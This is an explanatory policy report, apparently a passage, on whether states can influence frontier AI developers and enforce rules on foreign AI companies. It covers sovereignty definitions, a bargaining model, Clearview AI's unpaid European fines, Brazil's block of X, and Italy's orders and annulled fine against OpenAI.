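# National autonomy in AI policy: whether a state can influence frontier AI development and enforce its rules on foreign AI companies

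## What autonomy means and what a state needs to enforce a rule abroad

National autonomy in AI policy is a state's ability to influence how companies develop advanced AI and to enforce its own rules on the AI companies that serve its people. It matters because very few companies, known as frontier developers, train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Almost all frontier developers are American (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known) or Chinese, like DeepSeek. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites figures from South Korea's science ministry, which counted 59 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, puts the American share of the world's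 AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. Around 160 countries have no data centre built for AI.

Most governments are trying to regulate products made by companies subject to another country's laws. Influence here means changing what a developer does before or while it trains a model, such as which data it uses, which dangers it tests for or whether it delays a release. Enforcement means making the company obey a rule in the state's own market, for instance by checking users' ages, deleting personal data or paying a fine. A state can have either without the other. A regulator may force a company to add an age check to its chatbot without having any say in how the company develops its next model. Government scientists may persuade a developer to fix a flaw even if they can't punish it for refusing.

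### Autonomy and AI sovereignty

Governments more often speak of AI sovereignty, a broader and disputed term for national control over AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) sorts uses of the term into "harder" and "softer" ones. The harder sense requires every layer of a country's AI to be domestic, from the chips to the applications. The softer sense requires the country to keep some strategic control and regulatory leverage over the foreign AI it depends on.

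The harder reading has several versions. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition, defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. The chipmaker Nvidia defines it as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Nvidia has a commercial reason to favor this definition because it sells the infrastructure, though that doesn't make the definition wrong. Ray (2025) points out in *Sovereign remedies* that Nvidia's chief executive declared that every country needs sovereign AI when he ended an Asian tour that led to deals for national language models and supercomputers.

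Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who does not sell chips, makes a better argument for the harder reading. In *The Moonshot*, he argued that if frontier capability is as important as it seems, and the United States as unreliable a supplier, a state that wants a sovereign strategy has to compete at the frontier. He called anything less "sovereignty theatre". In an interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he explained that American developers use their best models to build the next ones and spend the revenue on more computing power, so a lead of a few months compounds. Eventually, he argued, countries without frontier models cannot resist demands about land, resources or military bases. But Leicht disputes the premises, since cheaper models from fast followers may stay close enough to the frontier and bilateral deals with Washington may hold.

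Most policy institutes prefer the weaker definition, largely because they think the stronger one is unachievable. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that enhance a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI. They consider independence across all the layers infeasible for almost any country because a few suppliers dominate so many of them, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Song and colleagues describe sovereignty as a matter of "agency and choice", and argue that a government loses some of it by rejecting the best foreign models for the sake of sovereignty. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) emphasizes a state's ability to govern strategically important AI systems under its own laws, with enough operational control over data, computing, model adaptation and safety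 to do so. The definition closest to autonomy is in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, which describes sovereign AI as letting a country influence, develop and deploy the technology in line with its national interests. Stanford HAI warns that all such definitions may give governments a false sense of security while vendors keep the real leverage.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, turned the spectrum into arithmetic. Their sovereignty score is a weighted sum,

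S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N,

where D, C, M and N stand for a country's capacity in data, computing, models and norms. Each runs from 0 to 1 and rises with spending, at a diminishing rate, and the weights add up to one. A planner spreads the budget so that the last unit of money adds equally to the score wherever it goes, and opens the country to foreign technology until the extra benefit equals the extra risk. This may well help a finance ministry. But no foreign company appears in it that could refuse to do as it is told, and that refusal is the whole difficulty of enforcement. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of the competing definitions, also objects to single scores, because they hide the differences between the claims that governments make. Its conclusion about ownership is that territorial control of assets supplies only part of what practical autonomy requires.

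A country can have either ownership or autonomy without the other. It can host a data centre full of American chips running a Chinese model and have no say over the design of either, while a country with neither can still collect a fine from a company that keeps an office in its capital. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses two older terms, "interdependence sovereignty" for the ability to regulate what crosses the border and "domestic sovereignty" for effective control inside it. A state draws on both to enforce a rule against a foreign chatbot, and needs no model of its own for either.

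### Home states and deploying states

A developer's home state is where it is based, and the authorities there can compel it directly. A deploying state is one where people use a foreign developer's model but nobody makes it. *Global AI Governance—Part 1* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, 2024) applies this distinction, originally drawn between companies, to countries. It counts perhaps two to four genuine developer states, with a grey zone of countries whose firms heavily modify other people's models. In this field, middle powers are states or blocs that host no frontier developer but have enough market, regulatory or industrial weight to bargain. The category's boundaries are unclear, since Tanner and colleagues rank the European Union beside the United States and China as a leader in most layers of AI, including models.

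Home states have powers that no deploying state can match. Chatham House cites the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities make companies headquartered in the US hand over data stored in other countries. A home state can also cut off foreigners' access to AI models. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats this as proof that such an order can override a company's commercial interest in its foreign customers.

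How much a deploying state can achieve depends a good deal on the stage at which its rule applies. If it requires chatbots to show a warning to users under 18, the developer can add the warning for that country alone. But training produces one set of parameters that serves users in every country, so if the state requires the developer to keep certain copyrighted works out of the training data, the developer has to change the model for everyone, train a separate one for that country, or withdraw. A separate model is rarely attractive. Hacker and colleagues put the cost of developing one as capable as GPT-4, a system from 2023, at around 100 million dollars, and called that estimate conservative. A duty at the training stage therefore affects users and engineers in other countries. (The spread of EU rules because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere is called the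 Brussels Effect.) Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act imposes such a duty by extending European copyright rules to training outside Europe. Hacker and colleagues describe this as a controversial break with the principle that copyright stops at the border.

Duties that apply when a model is used reach less far, but they are much easier to enforce because the deployer, such as a bank or hospital that builds a foreign model into its service, is inside the territory. *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, argues that even small states can regulate deployers well, because deployers are numerous, lack market power and want their rivals held to the same rules. But deployers cannot fix some risks of a general-purpose model, as Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer concede, and millions of people use chatbots directly from the developer, with no local deployer in between.

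### The right to make a rule and the power to enforce it

International law treats making a rule and compelling obedience to it as different acts. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, sets out the categories in the American Law Institute's restatement of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance with it. (Jurisdiction to adjudicate, the authority of courts and tribunals to apply the law, lies between them.)

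States have wide authority to make rules that apply to conduct abroad, known as jurisdiction to prescribe. Under the restatement, a state needs a "genuine connection" with what it regulates, and a section reproduced on the casebook site H2O accepts conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside the territory. Courts have used this authority freely. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurers based in Britain, although British law already regulated them. In a 1988 competition case about wood pulp, the European Court of Justice refused to limit its own rules out of deference to other states. Some connections are too weak, and Ryngaert doubts that clearing a payment in dollars through an American bank should be enough. A company that sells a chatbot to a state's residents has a much stronger connection to that state, so the state's right to regulate it is seldom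 the main obstacle.

Enforcement is the weak point in a state's power over foreign companies. The classic authority is *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, which arose from a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that a state may exercise jurisdiction at home over acts committed abroad, but may not use its power on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. A regulator in Rome can therefore fine a company in San Francisco but cannot send bailiffs there to collect the money.

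To enforce a rule on a foreign company, a state needs something within its own borders to act on. The most useful thing is an establishment, meaning a legal presence such as a subsidiary, which gives the regulator someone to serve with papers and perhaps assets to seize. The value of those assets varies. A regulator collecting a fine would recover less from a rented sales office than from a year of unpaid invoices owed by local customers. Hacker and colleagues observe that small states usually cannot reach either the people responsible for a breach or the offender's assets. Some governments try to create a local presence, and Ray lists this among the stated aims of sovereign AI projects, as a way to hold companies accountable in the absence of global rules.

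A less demanding approach is to require a foreign company to appoint an authorised representative, a local person or firm that answers to regulators. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains such a duty, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the board of European privacy regulators, explains in *Guidelines 3/2018* (2019). The representative is mainly a point of contact. As the law firm A&L Goodbody noted in *EDPB publishes finalised Guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR*, regulators can start proceedings through the representative, but it does not become liable in the company's place. It is liable only for its own duties to keep records and supply information. A company that intends to ignore the law can also decline to appoint a representative. According to JD Supra, the EDPB commissioned a study of what regulators can do about companies that neither cooperate nor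 have a representative in Europe.

The state's remaining option is to ask for help from authorities where the company does have assets, but few formal mechanisms exist for this. Captain Compliance's *Unlocking Global Data Protection*, a trade summary of a report by Helena Kastlová, describes binding instruments for cooperation between privacy regulators as scarce and their practical use as limited.

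### The levers

Fines, the usual sanction, depend on everything just described, but blocking does not. A state can order the internet providers and app stores in its territory to cut off a service, wherever the company is based, although much of the harm falls on its own citizens and some of them will get around the block.

A state uses the same power when it makes access to its market conditional on obeying its rules. China has gone furthest with this. Tanner and colleagues recall that it gained control through restrictions that drove out Google and Yahoo. The European version is milder. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but dismisses regulation without independent capability as "dependence management". That seems too harsh about enforcement. It is fairer about influence, because a rule about the European market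 gives Brussels no part in a developer's decisions about what to build next.

Procurement lets a government impose contract terms as a customer, without needing a law that applies abroad. Hacker and colleagues suggest that states could amass demand to gain negotiating power, though they are unsure that it would pay off. A few countries also supply inputs essential to AI developers, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Brookings thinks states should not use these positions to exert pressure, but Leicht thinks a coalition building its own frontier model would have to do so.

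Technical expertise can make a state useful to a developer as well as better able to enforce rules against it. A regulator that cannot test a model will struggle to prove a breach and cannot tell the developer anything new about the model. Budgets vary widely. In 2024, Hacker and colleagues compared 46.5 million euros for the EU's AI Office with 116 million for Britain's AI Safety Institute, although the EU, unlike Britain, had a binding AI law.

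States can strengthen their other levers by acting together. Hacker and colleagues favour working through the bodies that write international technical standards, where each national member usually has one vote. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that middle powers pool their leverage and bargain together for access to frontier models, but admits that the United States might split the group by targeting its members one by one. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects like-minded countries to form clubs that run into trouble because the stakes are high and the members' interests differ.

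### A simple bargaining model

A small model shows how these pieces fit together. A foreign company facing a state's rule can do one of three things. It can comply, at cost C. It can leave, and lose V, the value of that market to it. Or it can stay and defy the rule. Defiance has an expected cost of pF + qV, where F is the fine, p is the chance that the state collects it and q is the chance that the state blocks the service. The company complies when

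C < V and C < pF + qV.

A foreign company's establishment and assets in the state raise p. The state's means and will to block the company raise q. Procurement and joint action with other states raise V, because they put more of the company's business at stake.

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, and C is 30 throughout.

| Situation | V | F | p | q | pF + qV | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
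| Subsidiary with local assets | 200 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 60 | complies |
| No local presence, block unlikely | 200 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 6.5 | defies |
| The same, with ten times the fine | 200 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29 | defies |
| No local presence, credible block | 200 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 52.5 | complies |
| Small market, subsidiary with assets | 20 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 42 | leaves |

In the second row, the company defies a rule it could easily afford to follow because it expects to lose only 6.5 million by ignoring it. A tenfold fine would not make it comply, since the state would probably never collect. A credible threat to block would, but q has to rise to about 14 per cent if the other numbers in that row stay the same.

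The last row shows the small state's problem. Compliance costs the company more than the market is worth, so better enforcement makes it leave rather than change its conduct. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* similarly argues that frontier companies may not offer their full range of products where profits are small and compliance has some cost.

Duties at the training stage raise C, often by a lot. If C is 250 million in the 200-million market, no combination of p and q produces compliance, because the company can always limit its loss to 200 million by leaving. Three such states acting together put 600 million at stake. If each keeps its fine of 50 million and its 5 per cent chance of collecting it, the company complies once the chance of a joint block passes about 40 per cent, which is a demanding threshold but a possible one.

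The state enforces only if the benefit, B, exceeds the expected loss from retaliation, R, plus the expected loss from going without the service, L. Suppose B is 60, and the state sees a 10 per cent chance of retaliation that would lose it 400 and a 10 per cent chance of losing a service worth 300 to its people. R + L is then 40 + 30 = 70, which is more than B, so the state does not enforce. A company that can make the same calculation will treat q as close to zero, which puts it back in the second row of the table, whatever the terms of the statute.

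Retaliation need not involve AI. Leicht mentions tariffs and intelligence sharing, and Brookings mentions licences for advanced chips. Both were discussing middle powers that build AI capacity together, which would probably annoy Washington more than a fine would. Ownership also affects L. If a domestic or open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) could replace most of the lost service, reducing the harm from losing it from 300 to 100, L would fall from 30 to 10 and the state would enforce. A second-rate national model may therefore be worth having even if hardly anyone uses it.

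The model leaves out reputation and repeated dealings. A company that openly defies one regulator may lose business customers in other countries. A developer that gives in to one state can expect the next to ask for the same, which makes C larger than it looks, and a state that backs down once will find its later threats taken less seriously. The model also omits some of a company's options, such as lobbying to change the rule, complying in part, or withholding one product while selling the rest. It fits open-weight AI poorly, because blocking the developer's website does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. It also assumes that the company is free to choose, but its home state can take that choice away.

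## Collecting fines from absent companies: Clearview AI in Europe and X in Brazil

In the bargaining model, a firm can defy a rule if it has nothing to lose in the state's territory. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, fits this description about as closely as a real firm can. It is not a frontier developer, but European regulators have pursued it since 2021, and its case is a good test of how well fines work against a company that stays away.

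Clearview's software collects pictures of faces from the public internet. An algorithm converts each face into a vector, a string of numbers, which the company stores with the picture and related data. A police officer can upload a photograph of an unknown person and get back the pictures with the most similar vectors, often with links that reveal who the person is. The official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes the clients as public and private bodies working in national security or criminal law enforcement. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Walmart and Bank of America have also used the software.

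### Why European law applied

Clearview denies that the GDPR covers it. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said in 2024 that it had no place of business and no customers in the EU, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia. But Article 3(2)(b) of the GDPR applies even to a company with no office or customers in the EU if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people there. Whether it covers Clearview therefore depends on where the people in its photographs are.

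It is less obvious that Clearview monitors anyone, since it only keeps an archive and the police do the searching. The Upper Tribunal, a British appeal body applying both the EU law and its British copy, held that monitoring includes automatically collecting and sorting data to profile people later, even if no human is watching. It also held that the law covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring by someone else, such as a police client.

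Italy was the first country to fine Clearview. Its regulator treated the company's failure to appoint an EU representative as a breach in itself (EDPB, *Facial recognition*, 2022). The Greek case began after Clearview did not satisfy one person's request to see their own data (EDPB, *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*, 2022). France gave the company two months to comply and then charged it 100,000 euros a day (IAPP, *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*). The Dutch regulator attached penalties to its orders from the start, capped at 5.1 million euros (Privacy Laws & Business, *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*).

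| Country | Date of decision | Amount | Orders | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20m | Stop collecting; erase data on people in Italy; appoint an EU representative | Unpaid, and data still held, in April 2025 |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5m | Stop collecting and delete data on UK residents | On appeal; latest hearing October 2026 |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20m | Answer an access request; stop collecting; delete data on people in Greece | Unpaid in April 2025; regulator says it cannot collect |
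| France | 17 October 2022 and 13 April 2023 | €20m, then €5.2m | Stop collecting without a legal basis; answer access requests; delete data on people in France | Unpaid in April 2025; no proof of compliance |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5m, plus up to €5.1m for disobedience | Four orders to end the violations | Unpaid in April 2025; Clearview did not object and so cannot appeal |

The EU penalties, excluding the additional Dutch penalty, total 95.7 million euros. Solomon found in April 2025 that Clearview had paid none of it, and the regulators' statements are consistent with this. The Greek authority told the newsroom that it could not register its fine for collection because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian authority, was still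 looking for a way to collect in April 2025. In October 2025, noyb said Clearview was still ignoring the European decisions.

The deletion orders seem to have been no more effective. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) notes that the French regulator received no proof of compliance. The Dutch regulator found that the violations were still going on when it made its decision. Austria's regulator imposed no fine but ordered Clearview to erase one complainant's data. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) put the database at over 30 billion images, and by October 2025 Clearview was claiming more than 60 billion, according to noyb. The only sign of compliance is that Clearview told the Hamburg regulator it had deleted certain data.

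Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that the company could not delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photo whether someone is French. The argument has some merit, although the company caused the difficulty by collecting photos indiscriminately. If Clearview cannot identify one country's residents, complying with a deletion order could be ruinous. In London, the company has argued that such an order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

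### The British litigation

Clearview did not challenge the fines from EU regulators, but it appealed against the British one and initially won. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction because Clearview's processing fell outside the material scope of the law. The company's clients were foreign security and police bodies, and the GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law.

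The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. It held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves, and does not extend to a private company merely because its work overlaps with that of its state clients. It sent the question of whether the fine was justified back to the lower tribunal. In December it gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to an update to the ICO's notice *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

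The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) takes Clearview's three grounds from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner. Clearview argues that it does not monitor behaviour itself, that its processing does not relate to its clients' monitoring, and that the law does not cover services to foreign states anyway. Privacy International replies that the third ground cannot help Clearview unless it wins the first, and that only states can claim state immunity. If the Commissioner wins, the case will go back to the First-tier Tribunal for arguments about the fine itself, more than four years after he imposed it, and he will then still have to collect the money.

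### Why an American court will not collect the fine

In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024), Mulcaire called the Dutch penalty "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable". He is probably right that it is unenforceable. Suppose the Greek regulator tried to collect its 20 million euro fine in New York.

To collect a fine from Clearview, a state would first have to notify the company. Greece's foreign ministry tried to do this through the consulate in New York, but no representative came to receive the papers, according to a consular document from September 2024, two years after the decision. Italy tried the same route and got no reply. Its state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm.

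A Greek court would then have to confirm the fine, because New York's statute on foreign money judgments covers only court judgments, and a data protection authority is not a court.

Even a confirmed fine would fail at the next step, because the same statute excludes fines and other penalties. American judge-made law has the same result. Chief Justice Marshall wrote in 1825 that the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another, and the American Law Institute's restatement keeps the rule unless a statute or an international agreement provides otherwise. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a foreign law is penal if it punishes an offence against the public rather than compensating a private person. A GDPR fine is meant to deter and the money goes to the state, so it would be hard to present as compensation.

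A treaty could remove this obstacle, but none exists. According to Solomon, the EDPB's 2021 study of uncooperative companies warned that countries including the United States do not treat foreign administrative penalties as binding. Even with a treaty, Clearview could argue that Greece never had jurisdiction over a company with no Greek office or customers. Scorza's hope that an American judge would order compliance once Clearview was notified therefore looks optimistic.

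Officials told Solomon that the Greek regulator chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight and did not expect to collect it.

### Other ways to reach the company

French and Italian officials have sought help from the US Federal Trade Commission, which can help foreign agencies investigate but has no general power to collect their fines. The US government is also a Clearview customer, with Immigration and Customs Enforcement among the company's main clients.

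The Dutch regulator turned to the users it could reach, warning Dutch organisations that they would face penalties for using Clearview. Sweden's regulator had already fined the national police for using it in 2021. Penalising users works, and it probably helps keep the product out of European police stations. But it doesn't help the Europeans whose faces are in a database that American police search.

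The Dutch authority also began to investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. The same American rule on penalties would apply to a fine on a director who lives in the United States, so the fine would mainly affect a director with property in Europe.

Criminal law may have slightly more force. On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. It relied on Article 84 of the GDPR, which lets member states add their own penalties, and section 63 of Austria's data protection act. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) noted that executives could face jail. Extradition is unlikely because section 63 carries at most one year in prison, and American extradition treaties usually require an offence punishable by more than a year in both countries. A European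 arrest warrant has a lower threshold, so the realistic threat is arrest on a trip to Europe. Managers who don't need to travel there can avoid that risk with little inconvenience.

Private claims might be easier to enforce in the United States than regulators' fines. The GDPR gives individuals a right to compensation, and a European damages award would not be a penalty under the *Huntington* test, although Clearview would still contest the European court's jurisdiction. The American lawsuits suggest what such claims could achieve. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under Illinois' biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the United States, so it does change its conduct when a court can compel it. Money has been harder to get, even in Clearview's home country. In a separate class action, Clearview offered the plaintiffs a share in the company's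 future value instead of cash, but a federal appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026 (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*).

### Brazil's block of X

Brazil's dispute with X, Elon Musk's social network, began with court orders to suspend particular accounts. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court issued the orders while leading inquiries into disinformation and attacks on Brazil's democratic institutions, and X refused to carry out some of them. On 17 August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, saying that he had threatened to arrest its legal representative. X then had no office in the country, much like Clearview in Europe.

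On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative, and the court posted the demand on X. X let the deadline pass. On 30 August Moraes ordered the whole service suspended in Brazil, and the telecoms regulator, Anatel, passed the order to internet providers. Anyone who reached X through a VPN, which disguises a user's location, would face a fine of 50,000 reais a day (about 9,000 dollars at the time). A panel of five justices, including Moraes, upheld the block on 2 September.

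To collect X's fines, he also froze the accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet provider owned by SpaceX, because X had few funds left in Brazil. His ground was that Musk controlled both companies and they formed one economic group. Starlink, which needed Anatel's licence to operate, at first refused to block X for its customers but later complied. On 13 September the court transferred 18.35 million reais (about 3.3 million dollars) from the two companies to the treasury, including some 11 million reais from Starlink.

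Moraes then unfroze the bank accounts but kept the block. On 18 September X came back online for many Brazilians after it changed servers. X called the return inadvertent, but Moraes imposed a further fine of five million reais a day. On 20 September X named a representative. It also blocked the disputed accounts and paid the rest of the fines, which brought the total to about 28.6 million reais. Moraes restored the service on 8 October, 39 days after the block began.

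### Why Brazil succeeded

X had about 20 million Brazilian users, and advertisers paid to reach them. The block cost X revenue every day and sent users to competitors. Bluesky, a smaller rival, gained more than two million accounts in the first days. Clearview has no European sales to lose. If every internet provider in Europe blocked its website, its crawlers could keep collecting European faces from servers elsewhere, and American police would keep paying for them.

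Assets mattered too, though they don't seem to have been decisive. The court had its 18 million reais a week before X named a representative, so X's remaining incentive was to end the block. The assets do explain why Brazil's fines were more than symbolic. But a local subsidiary does not guarantee quick payment. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, has imposed about 4.5 billion euros in data protection fines and received barely 20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), because a court must confirm each fine before it falls due. In Brazil, by contrast, Moraes froze the accounts first and the companies had to contest it afterwards.

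The two companies also faced different demands. X had to name a lawyer and block some accounts, which it could do in days and for Brazil alone. Clearview would have to find and remove the data of people in Europe, but it says it cannot determine where the people in its database are.

Commercially, frontier developers are more like X. OpenAI, which Italy has also fined, has subscribers in the countries that regulate it and would lose their fees if it were blocked. But developers also train models on data about people who never became customers. In that respect they are closer to Clearview, because blocking a chatbot does not remove anyone's data from the model.

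### Objections to Brazil's methods

Critics objected that one judge had opened the inquiries, issued the orders (many under seal), and punished disobedience. The panel's vote only partly resolves this objection, because it came after the block had begun. The block also kept millions of people who had broken no law off X over a dispute about a small number of accounts. Moraes's defenders replied that X could have ended the block at any time by naming a representative, as Brazilian law required.

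The VPN fine was harder to defend because it threatened people who were not parties to the case for reading a website. Brazil's bar association asked the court to review it. Justice Luiz Fux, who voted for the block, wanted to limit the fine to people who used VPN access for unlawful speech. Moraes had also told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but he dropped that requirement within hours.

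Starlink's lawyers protested that it was a separate company, with shareholders who had no stake in X, and that it had no chance to defend itself before the freeze. This is a serious objection because foreign investors may keep less money in a country where a court can take it for a sister company's debts. It applies much less to the demand for a representative and the block on X, both of which Brazil could have imposed without freezing Starlink's assets. The US government objected to the whole approach, and in July 2025 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Moraes personally, which it lifted that December.

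## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there the next day and brought it back four weeks later with changes. The Garante then spent a year and a half preparing a fine, which a court in Rome annulled in 2026. Like Clearview, OpenAI had no European office when the case began, but it wanted European customers.

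### The emergency order

The case started with a bug that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations for about nine hours on 20 March 2023. The bug also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. OpenAI counted 440 people in Italy who might have been affected.

The Garante used the incident to examine the whole service. Its objections appear in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine. OpenAI had not told people that it trained its models on their data and had not identified a legal basis for doing so. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people. It was meant for users over 13, but OpenAI did not check their age.

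The Garante's president issued the order alone on 30 March, using a GDPR power to limit data processing temporarily. The order was addressed to OpenAI, not to internet providers, so ChatGPT still worked in Italy on 31 March, as *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (Casilli, 2023) noted. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy that evening. Telangana Today quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company deferred to the Italian government but was following all privacy laws. OpenAI refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March.

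ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy at the time. OpenAI offered to meet the regulator on 3 April, and on 11 April the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for lifting the order. The table combines the two conditions about privacy notices.

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the use of data in training, to non-users as well, and show users the notice before they sign up | 30 April | Published a notice and linked to it from the sign-up page |
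| Let people object to training on data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added an online form |
| Correct false personal data, or erase it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by email or form; said it was still researching correction |
| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest", which does not require consent |
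| Let users object to training on their conversations | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| Screen out minors by their stated age | 30 April | Asked for a date of birth, refused under-13s and let older teenagers confirm that a parent had agreed |
| Verify ages | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| Run a media campaign with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview and bought newspaper space without the Garante's agreement |

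ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The Garante had asked for the new tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI applied its changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante said in a statement, reported in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), that some of the additional information also went to users outside Europe. This was a small Brussels Effect, limited to the changes that were easy to make. OpenAI planned to use the Yoti check only in Italy, where users submitted a selfie, an identity document or a credit card.

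The conditions had much less effect on how OpenAI trained its models. None of them required OpenAI to retrain a model or remove data from one. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not exclude personal information from training altogether, because its models needed that information to learn how language works and to answer questions. When someone asked for erasure, OpenAI stopped the chatbot from repeating the information and filtered it out of the training data for future models. Italians therefore had some influence over later models, but only through individual erasure requests.

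### The fine

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, decided the case on 2 November and announced the result on 20 December. It fined OpenAI 15 million euros, about 1.58 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. Nine million was for the failings on transparency, legal basis and age checks. Another 320,000 euros was for reporting the data breach to the Irish regulator instead of the Garante.

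The remaining 5.68 million of the fine was for the earlier media campaign. The Garante had objected strongly when OpenAI ran that campaign without consulting it, and now ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI could have settled the fine by paying half of it within 60 days, but it appealed.

On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount. OpenAI did so in May, which gave Italy a reliable way to collect that no European regulator has had against Clearview. But on 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision, including the campaign, ruling that the Garante no longer had the right to decide the case.

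### The one-stop-shop rule

Under the GDPR, each national authority normally enforces the law on its own territory. The one-stop-shop rule makes an exception for a company that has an establishment in the EU and whose data processing affects people in several member states. The authority in the country of the company's main or only EU establishment becomes the lead authority, which runs the case and drafts the decision. The other authorities can object to the draft. A company with no EU establishment can face every national authority at once, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

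OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the responsible authority only on 15 February 2024, when it formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU. By then the Garante's formal proceedings had been open for 20 days, and all the conduct it later punished had already taken place.

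The Garante therefore divided the case, keeping the breaches it considered finished before 15 February 2024 and sending Ireland those still going on, including ChatGPT's false statements about people.

The court rejected that division. Its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), relies on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company creates its first EU establishment before an authority has made a final decision, the legal power to decide the case moves to the authority of the new establishment. The Garante had not made a final decision by 15 February 2024, so Judge Damiana Colla held that it should have sent the entire file to Dublin.

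The Garante relied on a passage in the opinion saying that the questions it addresses "mainly" concern continuing breaches. Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that long-running breaches are just the ones most likely to overlap with a change of establishment. She also objected on practical grounds that if competence depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the substance of a case before it knew whether the authority had any right to bring it.

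The Garante also argued that the rules in force when the breaches occurred should apply. Colla replied that only the facts had changed, not the rules. She noted that other European regulators had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. Because this point settled the appeal, she did not consider the company's nine other grounds or rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### Criticism and defence of the ruling

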